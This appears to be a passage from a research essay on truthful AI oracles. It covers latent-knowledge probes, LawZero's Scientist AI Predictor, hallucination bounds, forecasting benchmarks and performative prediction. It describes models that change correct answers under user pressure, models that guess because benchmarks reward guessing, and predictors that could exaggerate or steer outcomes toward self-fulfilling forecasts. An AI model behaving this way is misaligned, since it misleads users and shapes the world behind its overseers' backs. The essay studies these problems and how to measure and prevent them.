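A badly placed cut-off between YES and NO is enough to explain this result, so it isn't evidence of flattery. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) comes closer to such evidence because it studies models under pressure to change their answers. It tested reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, on questions with four options. In some cases the written reasoning stayed sound but the final answer changed under the pressure. In 84% of one group of failures, the model gave the correct letter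 the highest probability of the four just after the reasoning and before the answer.

Both measurements needed little access to the model's internals, because they used only how strongly it favoured each possible answer. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* calls its method a behavioural probe for this reason. To examine the internals more closely, researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that uses the numbers inside the network to predict whether a statement is true.

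Probes can make the same mistake as the reporter in the vault. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) considers probes fit to cases where a model complies with an instruction about which answer to give. If the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the truth, a probe that has learned to detect the prescribed answer cannot be distinguished in those cases from one that detects the truth. The probe can fail in a new setting even though a simple classifier could still have recovered the truth from the network.

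These experiments are good evidence that a model can have the right answer and still give a wrong one. But the researchers already had the correct answers and could check the margins and probes against them. For a fact that nobody can check, they would have to trust that the same method still worked.

### Ten reports and ten copies

Even a model whose answers aren't tailored to please anyone can go wrong by counting how often people repeat a claim. Suppose a doctor thinks the odds that a new treatment works are 1 to 1. A trial has an 80% chance of producing a favourable report if the treatment works and a 40% chance if it doesn't. Such a report is twice as likely if the treatment works, so by Bayes' rule it doubles the odds to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%.

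If ten separate trials each produce a favourable report, and their errors are independent, each report doubles the odds again. Ten doublings give odds of 1,024 to 1, or a probability of about 99.9%. But suppose ten websites have all copied the report of a single trial. The first copy doubles the odds. Given the first, the other nine are just as likely to appear whether or not the treatment works, so the odds remain 2 to 1.

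Adding one page about a separate trial in which the treatment failed halves the odds, if such a report is twice as likely when the treatment doesn't work. The odds are then 512 to 1 if the ten favourable reports were independent, and back to 1 to 1 if they were copies.

A model that only predicts text has to estimate what the next page will say. Ten of the eleven pages say "works", so if the next page comes from the same mixture, the model should give "works" a probability of about 91%. That would be a good prediction of the page whether the reports were independent or copied. As an estimate of whether the treatment works, however, 91% is too low if the reports were independent and much too high if they were copies.

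Deleting duplicate pages before training would help only with copies that kept roughly the same wording. A newspaper article, a translation and a forum post can all depend on one trial yet share almost no phrases. To weigh them properly, a system has to represent how each one came to exist.

### Recording who said what

LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has proposed a system meant to do this. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a Scientist AI Predictor that takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for which the Predictor might return 0.05. A language model also computes probabilities, but for the next piece of text.

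The two systems also learn from different data. Before training, software would record direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs, and proven statements as facts. It would record nearly everything else as a "communication act", a record that a particular source said something at a particular time and place. Bengio and colleagues call this process contextualization.

For example, the Flat Earth Society claims on its website that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The training data would correctly record that the society made this claim in 2025. The claim itself would be a hypothesis, and the Predictor should give it a tiny probability because it conflicts with so much other evidence. The same method works for utterances that are neither true nor false, such as "Hello!", because the data only records that someone said them. It also works for contested moral claims, so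 the designers can record who made them without first deciding whether such claims can be true.

If the system learned only from these records, it might become very good at predicting who says what without ever estimating what is true about the treatment. Bengio and colleagues therefore add a component called the Explainer, which proposes unobserved statements that could help explain a record. Whenever a source claims X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among these statements. The truth of X becomes a hidden variable, which the system never observes directly and has to infer.

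The trial report shows how this can work. Write X for "the treatment works". The probability that a trial produces a favourable report is

P(report) = P(report | X) × P(X) + P(report | not X) × P(not X).

With the doctor's numbers, the probability of the report is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6. Cases where the treatment works contribute 0.4 to that total, so once the report appears, the probability of X becomes 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or 67%, as before. The probability the system gives X affects how well it predicts the report, so training can adjust that probability even if no record states X as a fact.

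The Explainer can also be used after training to propose several sets of relevant statements. The Predictor estimates how likely each statement is, and the results are averaged. Bengio and colleagues compare such a set to a sketch of a mathematical proof, which can justify more confidence in a conjecture than a first impression would. The Explainer only selects which statements to consider, and the Predictor supplies all the probabilities.

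Labelling ten web pages with their sources doesn't by itself show that nine of them copied the tenth. A system that treated the sources as independent would still arrive at 1,024 to 1. To avoid this error, the system also has to infer the copying, perhaps from dates and shared errors, as a further hidden fact about how the pages came to exist. Contextualization only keeps the information needed for that inference.

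### The argument for accuracy

Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor to approximate what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the same data. This reasoner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible account of the world, and updates it on all the data by Bayes' rule to get the posterior. Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest if its answers approximate the posterior and are not influenced by the effects they might have. A Predictor that is honest in this sense can still be wrong, for instance because the data are poor.

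The argument for accuracy starts with contextualization, which gives the system true records to learn from even when the sources are wrong. The hidden variables then direct training towards the facts behind what people say. The training penalty is lowest when the Predictor's answers match the posterior exactly, so the answers should approach the posterior with enough computation.

In the last step, Bengio and colleagues address overconfidence. They count a failure whenever the Predictor is nearly certain of something and the ideal reasoner isn't. With one choice of thresholds, the Predictor fails if it gives a statement a probability above 95% when the ideal reasoner's posterior is below 90%, or a probability below 5% when that posterior is above 10%. They prove that such failures become arbitrarily rare as training continues.

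The proof is short because it assumes that the Predictor converges to the posterior on nearly all the questions users will ask. Every failure of this kind involves a gap of more than five percentage points, so failures must become rare as the gaps shrink. It is harder to establish that a real system would converge in this way, and Bengio and colleagues present the convergence as an assumption. They also specify what the contextualizing software must achieve but do not provide a finished algorithm for it. Their separate argument that the Predictor would be safe depends on how training selects among imperfect versions of it.

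### Do factual questions keep their meaning?

Bengio and colleagues themselves raise the objection that, outside mathematics and the formal sciences, almost all the data would consist of communication acts, such as "a doctor said that the treatment works". Users would still ask questions in the factual form, such as "the treatment works". If the data contained few factual statements about a subject, the system may not have learned what the factual form means there.

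They reply that the Explainer's rule gives the system practice in every subject. Each time a historian claims something about a battle, the system has to assign a probability to the claim itself, even if the data contain no direct observation of the battle. The dataset would also include many real measurements, such as those from medical studies, which train the factual form directly.

This shows that the system would use the factual form everywhere, but it doesn't show that the form would always mean the same thing. A hidden variable labelled "the treatment works" might come to mean "well-informed people believe that the treatment works". That belief would also explain what doctors write, and the Predictor would in effect contain a human simulator. Friedl and colleagues state that their results apply to non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI as well as to agents. Francis Rhys Ward, one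 of their two lead authors, also co-authored LawZero's paper.

Bengio and colleagues expect the system to settle on the factual meaning because it explains more of the data with fewer assumptions. If a compound has a certain property, that one fact can account for laboratory measurements, textbook entries, patients' complaints and translations of all of them. A variable that tracked only opinion would need further assumptions to explain the measurements. This argument seems plausible for a drug tested in many trials, but less convincing for a folk remedy that thousands of people recommend and nobody has tested, because opinion explains nearly all the data about it. The Predictor is supposed to express uncertainty in such cases, but it would first have to detect them.

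They say the framework needs two assumptions that it doesn't prove and that remain to be tested. One is that, with enough data, the best explanations will usually give a central role to facts about the world, not only to what people say. The other is that the Predictor will interpret statements as users intend them, or at least won't confidently misinterpret them.

They also suggest how to test them in a working system. Researchers could ask about the same claim in both forms and check that the answers differ when they should. The probability that the treatment works should stay the same when someone rephrases or translates the question, and should fall if the probability that it doesn't work rises. The most informative test would use subjects where the system saw mostly communication acts in training but researchers have their own measurements to compare with its answers.

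Separating the two kinds of record could also cause problems. LawZero lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement, and Bengio and colleagues do the same with "The Earth orbits the Sun". Both are true, but neither is a single measurement, a program's output or a proof. Somebody has to decide which well-established conclusions count as facts, and the system will then treat those decisions as observations.

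Even a measurement needs careful wording. On the night of the screen, "the camera recorded an image of a diamond at 2 a.m." is true, but "the diamond was in the vault at 2 a.m." is false. If the software stores the second sentence as a fact, the Predictor starts with the error it was meant to detect. Bengio and colleagues expect a few mistaken records, and recommend checking the data and giving more cautious answers where mistakes could be dangerous.

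If the software stores the first sentence, whether the diamond is present remains a hidden variable, and the Explainer can propose a thief with a screen as another explanation of the image. But it can only propose what it can put into words. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network might represent things that are never expressed as statements, and they describe the problem of eliciting latent knowledge as only partly mitigated.

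## How far can answers reach beyond the training data?

Even if LawZero's Predictor works as intended and reports what the evidence supports instead of what people write, it has only the evidence in its dataset. Bengio and colleagues accept that more computing power doesn't add to that evidence. Whether the Predictor can work out a particular fact depends on how that fact relates to the data.

Some facts follow from the data by reasoning alone. The product of 48,617 and 90,203 probably isn't on any web page, but anyone who can multiply can work it out.

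Other facts are spread across records that nobody has put together. One paper might report that drug A blocks a certain liver enzyme, and another that the same enzyme breaks down drug B. Together they suggest that a patient who takes both drugs will end up with too much of drug B in her blood, even if no one has read both papers.

Some facts left no trace. If a nurse tossed a coin in 1911 and told nobody how it landed, no amount of reading or reasoning will recover the result. If her diary turned up with the result in it, the fact would be easy to look up. These categories therefore describe a fact's relation to a particular body of data, and a fact's category can change when the data do.

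Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala drew a related distinction in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) between systematic facts, which follow from rules, and arbitrary facts, which a system has to learn one at a time. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) give the inequality 2.345754 < 8.754 as an example of a systematic fact and the year *The Shining* appeared as an example of an arbitrary one. They argue that scientific discoveries often fit neither category, because a scientist makes a plausible guess that the existing evidence favours but doesn't settle, like the guess about drugs A and B.

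### A cap on what answers can reveal

Information theory puts a limit on answers about facts that reach the system only through data. It measures uncertainty in bits, and a yes-or-no fact with even odds carries one bit of it. The mutual information between a fact F and some data D, written I(F;D), is the average amount by which seeing the data reduces uncertainty about the fact. The data processing inequality states that if F affects an answer A only through D, then

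I(F;A) ≤ I(F;D).

A system's answer cannot be more informative about a fact than the data it is based on. These data include everything the system receives, so a hint in the user's question counts too.

For example, suppose that a patient either had a certain infection as a child or didn't, with even odds, and that the only trace is an old test that gives the right result 80% of the time in both cases. After seeing the result, the remaining uncertainty is

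−0.8 × log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits,

so the test carries about 0.28 bits. The best possible answer repeats the test result, and over many such patients it will be right 80% of the time. A system far more intelligent than any doctor would do no better.

Surprisingly, a second test of the same quality doesn't raise this cap on accuracy. If both results agree, the answer is right about 94% of the time, but if they disagree the system can only guess, and the overall figure is still 80%. The second test does add information (the total rises to 0.46 bits) because the system can now tell the strong cases from the hopeless ones. With a third test, the system can go with the majority, which is right in

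0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

of cases, or 89.6%. All this requires the tests to make their errors independently. Three copies of one result would leave the cap at 80%, just as copied reports of one trial added nothing to the case for a treatment.

A poorly designed system might do worse than 89.6% with three tests, and a better one could come closer to that figure. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes the general point that more computation can let a system use more of the information in its inputs, but no more than they contain. Exceeding 89.6% requires new observations, such as a fourth and fifth test.

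An oracle can still tell people something new. The cap depends on what the data contain, which may be far more than anyone has extracted. The two drug papers, for example, already contained the warning about drug B. A more extreme case is the product of two enormous prime numbers. The product completely determines the primes, so in the sense of the inequality it contains all the information about them, but finding them may take more computing power than anyone has.

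Several researchers have therefore tried to measure the information that an observer with limited computing power can use. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) argues that such an observer can learn much more structure from data than went into the process that generated them. The rules of chess, for example, fit on a page, and a player with unlimited time to calculate would need nothing else. A real player gains a great deal from studying openings and endgames, although they follow from the rules.

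The inequality sets no useful limit on proving mathematical theorems, because once the axioms are fixed, an ideal reasoner has no uncertainty about anything that follows from them. It does limit answers about medicine or history, but nobody knows by how much, because nobody can calculate how much information the world's records contain about a given disease. The inequality is more useful for identifying what sort of help a system needs than for predicting how well it will do.

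### When the cases change

A system can also fall well short of the cap because the questions it receives differ from the cases it learned from. Researchers call this difference distribution shift.

Suppose a system learned about influenza during an epidemic, when half of all coughing patients had it. If a test is right 80% of the time, whether or not the patient has influenza, a coughing patient who tested positive during the epidemic had an 80% chance of having it. In summer, only 5% of coughing patients have influenza. Of every 1,000, 50 have it and 40 of those test positive, but so do 190 of the 950 who don't have it. Only 40 of the 230 positive results are correct, or about 17%. A system that still answers "80%" is now badly wrong, although it was perfectly calibrated during the epidemic and the test hasn't changed.

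A system with enough data on different seasons could make this correction. A new strain that the test often misses is harder to allow for, because it also changes the relation between the test and the disease. Strange wording can also cause errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, a question that may be rare in training text and that certain models may get wrong.

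Questions about the future always involve some shift from the training data, which all come from the past. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a language model isn't trained on documents in date order, so it also has to estimate each document's date. They thought it was unclear whether a model trained this way would generalise to times later than any in its data.

### Why models invent answers

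Language models also answer questions that their training data don't cover. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

False statements in the training text explain some hallucinations, but Kalai and colleagues prove that a model would produce them even if every statement it learned from were true. They start from the fact that a language model can also serve as a crude test of whether a statement is valid: count the statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability, and as an error otherwise. They imagine running this test on a mixture of half true statements and half random errors, and show that

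error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid ÷ erroneous) − δ.

The error rate is how often the model's output is false, and the misclassification rate is how often the test gets a statement wrong. The ratio is the number of possible valid statements divided by the number of possible errors. It is tiny for birthdays because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which here means the difference between the share of the model's output and the share of the training text that fall above the threshold. The first stage of training tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its penalty just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

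If a model's training data give it no way to tell true birthdays from false ones, and it produces birthdays as often as its training text did, many of the birthdays it gives will be false. People who write down someone's date of birth usually know it, so a model that learns to write as they do will produce equally definite dates for people it has no information about.

How often this happens depends on how many facts are missing, which can be estimated from the number of facts that appear exactly once. Suppose an ecologist catches 1,000 butterflies, and 200 of them belong to species she has caught only once. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates the chance that her next butterfly belongs to a new species as 200 out of 1,000, or 20%. If she had already found nearly all the species, she would have caught most of them more than once.

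Similarly, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears only once, then about 20% of further statements from the same source would be about people whose birthday never appeared in the training text. A model that gives dates for these people will nearly always be wrong, so Kalai and colleagues expect it to hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays. The model may have memorised the birthdays that appeared once, but their share provides an estimate of how many others are missing.

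In full, the bound for arbitrary facts is

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of training examples whose fact appears once, m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question and N is the number of examples. It holds with at least 99% probability. For birthdays with s at 20% and δ at zero, a billion examples give a minimum error rate of about 19%. With only a million examples the guaranteed minimum falls to about 8%, because the estimate is less certain.

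In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns ran simulations in which the hallucination rate rose and fell with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data, as the theory predicts. They also deliberately miscalibrated some models by giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples, which in some cases halved the hallucination rate.

### Does saying something new mean making things up?

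Kalai and colleagues don't think hallucination is inevitable in general. The theorem is about base models, which have been through only the first stage of training. A program that looked up known answers in a database, used a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. It would also be badly calibrated in their sense, since it wouldn't write as people do.

An oracle that returns probabilities has another option when it doesn't know the answer. If asked whether a stranger was born on 7 March, it can answer 1 in 365. Kalai and colleagues note that this would be a strange thing for a chatbot to say, but it is the right answer for someone with no information, and it is calibrated in the ordinary sense that one such claim in 365 is true. Part of the problem with chatbots is therefore that they have to assert an answer instead of giving its probability.

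Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, reached a more pessimistic result that doesn't depend on calibration. They show that, under certain assumptions, any model that produces statements outside its training data will very probably produce false ones, and that more training data alone can't prevent this. One assumption, taken from Kalai and Vempala, is that all the statements missing from the data are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays, but it rules out reasoning, since a model that can multiply has good grounds for preferring one product to another. The framework also defines a "fact" as a statement that the source of the training data could have produced, so a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it stated a truth that Wikipedia left out.

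Uzunoglu and colleagues drop the assumption of equal likelihood. They suppose that some unseen statements lie on a "frontier", where the data make them plausible but don't settle whether they are true. If a frontier statement has a 50% chance of being true, a model that produces such statements should make one discovery for every hallucination. At 10%, it should make one discovery for every nine hallucinations. At 90%, the ratio is reversed, though the discoveries will tend to be less adventurous.

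They then trained models to propose chemical formulas with specified properties and changes to DNA sequences with specified effects. A proposal counted as a discovery only if it exactly matched a result published after the models' knowledge cutoff. Models consistently made more discoveries when their training data contained more facts that appeared only once, and differences in the variety of the data didn't explain this. The effect weakened when repeated training made the models less calibrated. This is fairly good evidence that new truths and new falsehoods come from the same tendency to go beyond the data, at least in these two fields, so anyone who wants the discoveries needs some way to check the proposals.

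### Letting a system decline to answer

A system that may decline to answer can be much more reliable on the questions it does answer. The three tests for childhood infection all agree for 52% of patients. If the system gives the shared result for those patients and no answer for the other 48%, its error rate falls from 10.4% to 1.5%, even though it has no more information than before.

Most tests of language models discourage this, because they count "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so a guess can only raise the score. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers nearly all of them and gets more than three-quarters wrong. Its accuracy is still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which declines more often and makes far fewer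 errors.

One proposal is to tell the model the penalty for a mistake. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses 3. If the model is right with probability p, its expected score from answering is p − 3(1 − p). This is above zero only if p is more than 75%, so the model should say "I don't know" whenever it is less than 75% sure.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* also reports a trial of a simple safeguard on four models from 2025. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, then declined to answer if it judged its two answers inconsistent. The table shows the results when the question didn't mention a penalty. Each share of wrong answers is the difference between two published scores, so it may be off by a point.

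| Model | Correct without safeguard | Correct with safeguard | Wrong without safeguard | Wrong with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

GPT-5's correct answers fell by 7 percentage points and its wrong answers by 30. That would be an excellent trade for most medical questions, but a leaderboard that counts only correct answers would show it as a decline. Just stating the penalty also helped. When a mistake lost 1 point, GPT-5 averaged 0.18 points per question if told about the penalty and 0.05 if not. But with penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better to decline every question.

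Allowing a model to decline therefore isn't enough if it is bad at recognizing gaps in its knowledge, and models vary widely in this. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test in which 57 models received 200 invented names of bacterial species and could answer "NA" for any they didn't recognize. Overall, 33.6% of the replies described the invented species. The rate ranged from 0.5% for the best model, gpt-5-nano, to 92% for the worst, a small Llama model.

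### Mathematics without new data

Mathematics is the best test of how far reasoning alone can go, because answering a mathematical question requires no new facts about the world. Open problems are an especially strong test because nobody has written down an answer for a model to repeat.

Uzunoglu and colleagues note that while they were working on their paper, AI models contributed to two mathematical results. One is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem about polynomials. The other is a construction in which a solution of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids breaks down in finite time. People still have to check such proofs, but if the proofs hold up, it's hard to maintain that a language model can only repeat what people have already worked out.

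None of this shows that a model can recover facts that left no trace in its training data. Counting the letters in a word is a simpler example of what reasoning adds. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and found one. Reasoning helped because the question contained the answer, which isn't true of a question about Adam Kalai's birthday.

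### Forecasting after the data end

Forecasting is a different kind of test, because the outcome doesn't exist yet when the system answers. This also makes cheating difficult, since no training set can contain the outcome. The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) launched a benchmark of this kind, FutureEval, in February. It gives major AI models the same standard prompt and the same questions about future events in fields such as science, health and geopolitics, then scores their probabilities once the outcomes are known. It compares the models with the Metaculus community and a selected group of professional forecasters. Metaculus also runs tournaments for more elaborate forecasting systems. At the launch the professionals were ahead, and Metaculus projected that AI might pass its community by April 2026 and the professionals by mid-2027.

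The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the ForecastBench benchmark, announced in July that AI systems had probably matched the best human forecasters. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Out of hundreds of entrants, other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth.

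Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a professional forecaster, gives a more cautious reading. "Parity" on ForecastBench means that no statistically significant difference was found between the two groups, which doesn't show that they are equally good. He compares the tournaments to exhibition matches and doesn't think they prove that AI is the equal of the best human forecasters. A year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with them on social and political questions. His change of mind gives his view some weight, although he now has a commercial interest in the subject through his work with the AI forecasting company Preseen.

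Stories about trading profits are weaker evidence, because people who win large sums are much more likely to make the news than people who lose small ones. One of Preseen's developers, for example, reportedly turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market.

The results also come mostly from standard short-term questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* accepts that AI now equals or beats the best people on those, but reports that the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on the Forecasting Research Institute's test of conditional questions, such as how likely a market crash would be if a certain party won an election. That test was about a year old by November 2026, so its result may no longer hold. Forecasts decades ahead are hard to test at all. Human and AI forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In the summer of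 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, that year.

A system that forecasts as well as the best people may still be below the limit of what can be predicted. The information available today only partly indicates what will happen next month, and nobody knows how much more a better forecaster could get out of it. People and machines may now be close to the limit on some questions, or both may be far below it.

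### Searching and asking for experiments

The best forecasting systems also use information from outside their training data. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking a system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes, its scaffold had started three more copies of the model to work on parts of the question and had read 16 websites. After five minutes, it answered 7%. Preseen's system has read election results in Amharic and newsletters about the Pope's travel plans, and the British company Mantic gives its system paywalled data.

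If O is whatever such a system finds, the limit on its answers becomes I(F;A) ≤ I(F;D,O), which can be much higher than the limit without O. A search can find a birthday that never appeared in the training data, but it doesn't guarantee a better answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model whose developers rewarded guessing will still tend to guess when the search finds nothing, and that searching won't help it count letters.

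A system that searches for information may no longer be confined to answering. If it searches a stored copy of the web, nothing outside the computer changes until it replies. If it searches the live web, it sends requests to other people's machines. Most of these requests only fetch a page, but others could submit a form or place an order. FutureSearch's system looks like an oracle to its user, who gets a probability and an explanation, but whether it meets the definition depends on what its designers allow its requests to do.

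Experiments raise the same problem more sharply. Suppose someone asks a system about drugs A and B, and it replies that doctors should measure drug B in the blood of twenty patients who take both. As with a drug dose, this reply is merely an answer if a doctor reads it and decides what to do, but not if a scaffold sends it straight to an automated laboratory. In both cases, a system that picks the experiment because of what it expects to learn is choosing its output to produce an effect, as an agent does, even if that effect is only a better answer.

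In a more modest arrangement, people propose the experiments and the system estimates how much they would learn from each. For the patient with one old test, it could estimate that one more test of the same quality wouldn't make the final answer any more accurate on average, but that two more would raise its accuracy from 80% to 89.6%. The doctor could then decide whether that was worth two more blood samples. Bengio and colleagues would allow more automation, but they want the actions to be chosen by scaffold code that people can inspect, and they want the Predictor to estimate the chance of harm before the scaffold carries anything out.

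## What happens when an answer changes the fact it describes?

An answer can change the fact it describes if that fact depends on what people believe. If a respected oracle announces that a company will go bankrupt within a week, investors may take their money out and bankrupt it. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues give this example of a self-fulfilling prophecy in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019). They also point out that a share price forecast can make itself wrong, because the people who hear it take it into account when they trade. Other facts don't depend on belief. A new blood test can change what a doctor believes about a patient's childhood infection, but not whether the patient had it.

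*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) calls predictions that influence their own outcomes "performative". In one example, a bank predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default and so charges him a high interest rate. The higher payments make him even more likely to default, so the bank's estimate of the risk was too low for the loan it made. A traffic forecast can have the opposite effect, since a road stays clear if drivers hear it will be jammed and avoid it.

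A prediction changes nothing unless someone hears it or acts on it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of research on performative prediction, is therefore too broad in claiming that the effect occurs whenever a model's prediction concerns people. The survey also notes that changing the outcome is sometimes the purpose, as when doctors predict an illness early enough to prevent it.

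### Predictions that confirm themselves

A fixed point is a prediction that comes true once somebody publishes it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, use an invented rule about company profits that shows how far a fixed point can be from an ordinary forecast. When an oracle publishes a prediction, the company makes 70% of the profit it would otherwise have made, plus 60% of the predicted profit. If it would have made 6 without any prediction, and the oracle predicts 6, the profit is

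0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

Publishing 7.8 instead doesn't help, because the profit then rises to 8.88. The only prediction that comes true once published is 10.5, the solution of x = 4.2 + 0.6x.

The right answer to "What will the company's profit be?" depends on what the person asking wants to know, which the question doesn't specify. If she wants to know how the company would do without a forecast, the answer is 6. If she wants an announcement that will turn out to be true, it is 10.5, although 6.3 of that profit comes from the announcement itself. If the oracle announces 6, the company will make 7.8. Someone who knows the rule could predict that figure correctly, as long as she keeps her prediction to herself.

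An oracle can reach 10.5 without anyone looking for a fixed point. Suppose its trainers adjust it each year to match the last published result, and the company's underlying business doesn't change. Its predictions will then be 6, 7.8, 8.88, 9.53 and so on, approaching 10.5. Perdomo and colleagues call a model "performatively stable" if retraining it on the outcomes it helped to produce would leave it unchanged. They prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the penalty for errors has a suitable mathematical shape and the outcomes don't respond too strongly to changes in the model.

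If outcomes respond too strongly to forecasts, retraining may never settle on a stable forecast. For example, a road might have a 30-minute delay when there is no forecast, and each minute of forecast delay might keep away enough drivers to shorten the real delay by a minute. A forecast of 30 minutes then eliminates the delay. The retrained system forecasts no delay, the drivers come back, and the delay returns to 30 minutes. The forecasts alternate between 30 and 0 forever, although a forecast of 15 would be right every time.

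### When several answers would come true

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts the chance of a bank run, in which many customers withdraw their money at once. If the newspaper prints a probability p, the real chance of a run becomes

p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9).

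The part after the first p is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so any of those three forecasts would be correct. A forecast of 50% leads to a real chance of 47.6%, and a forecast of 70% leads to one of 71.8%. If the newspaper kept retraining its system on the results, the forecasts would drift to 10% if they started below 60%, and to 90% if they started above it. Both forecasts would be accurate, but they would have very different consequences for the bank.

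*Predictors as Agents* argues that a predictor could become an agent. If people use a powerful predictor to make decisions, its model of the world has to include the effects of its own predictions. To be accurate, it has to output a fixed point, which is a prediction that is still correct after people respond to it. There will often be several fixed points, and they will probably earn different scores. A system that picks the one with the best score is choosing its output for its effects, even if its developers only wanted accuracy.

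Abram Demski turned this worry into a short story, "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", posted on LessWrong in 2019. In the story, a company is building a machine to predict everything, and suspicion grows that it could become more accurate by making the world fit its predictions. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, a later reply to the discussion, argues that the machine wouldn't need a detailed model of itself for this to happen. It might only need a rough belief that very good predictors exist and that their predictions tend to come true.

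### Why exaggeration can score better than honesty

Proper scoring rules are only sure to reward honest forecasts if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues show how this can fail using a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. With one choice of numbers, a forecast of p makes the chance of heads 0.6 + 0.2p. The only forecast that matches the chance it produces is 75%, which has an average squared error of 0.1875. A forecast of 83% has a slightly lower average error of 0.1833, even though the chance of heads is then only about 77%.

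This happens because the average squared error has two parts. One measures how far the forecast is from the real chance, and the other measures how unpredictable the outcome is. Raising the forecast from 75% to 83% increases the first part, but it also makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the second part by more. The difference is greater in the bank example. The correct forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an average squared error of 0.09, but the lowest possible error, 0.054, comes from announcing that a run is certain, which causes one 94.6% of the time.

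Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has this problem in some cases, including cases with only one fixed point. They also show, under fairly mild assumptions, that a forecast with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero. In 948 simulated random cases with five possible outcomes, they scored forecasts by squared error. The best-scoring forecast missed the real probabilities by an average distance of 0.10, which is about the same as overestimating one outcome by 7 percentage points and underestimating another by 7.

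For questions with two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to accuracy as anyone likes, provided the forecast's influence has a known limit. But the closer the forecast gets, the more unevenly the rule has to reward precision at different probabilities. A human forecaster might earn millions of dollars for precision near 67% and a few cents for precision near 50%. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors.

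Methods that hold the outcome fixed while adjusting the forecast have more success. Ordinary retraining does this, since it treats last year's results as given. If it settles, it does so at a fixed point that depends on where it started, not on which fixed point would score best. This removes the incentive to exaggerate but doesn't protect the bank, because a newspaper that happened to start with a forecast of 61% would still end up at 90%.

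In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) argue that a stable model also has the drawback that its predictions can have a much higher average penalty than the best available. They develop methods for minimising that penalty directly, including the part that comes from the model's influence. This may be sensible for a lender whose penalty is the money it loses on bad loans, but it would train an oracle to influence the outcomes it was supposed to predict.

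The results so far concern which forecast would score best, and don't show that a trained system would find it. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists several ways it might. The system could search through possible forecasts and compare their expected scores. Developers might try many systems and keep the one that scored best, or customers might make the same choice in the market. A system trained entirely on past events might also start to use its influence once people began to act on its forecasts. Finally, developers might train powerful models by a method other than today's gradual adjustments.

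### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

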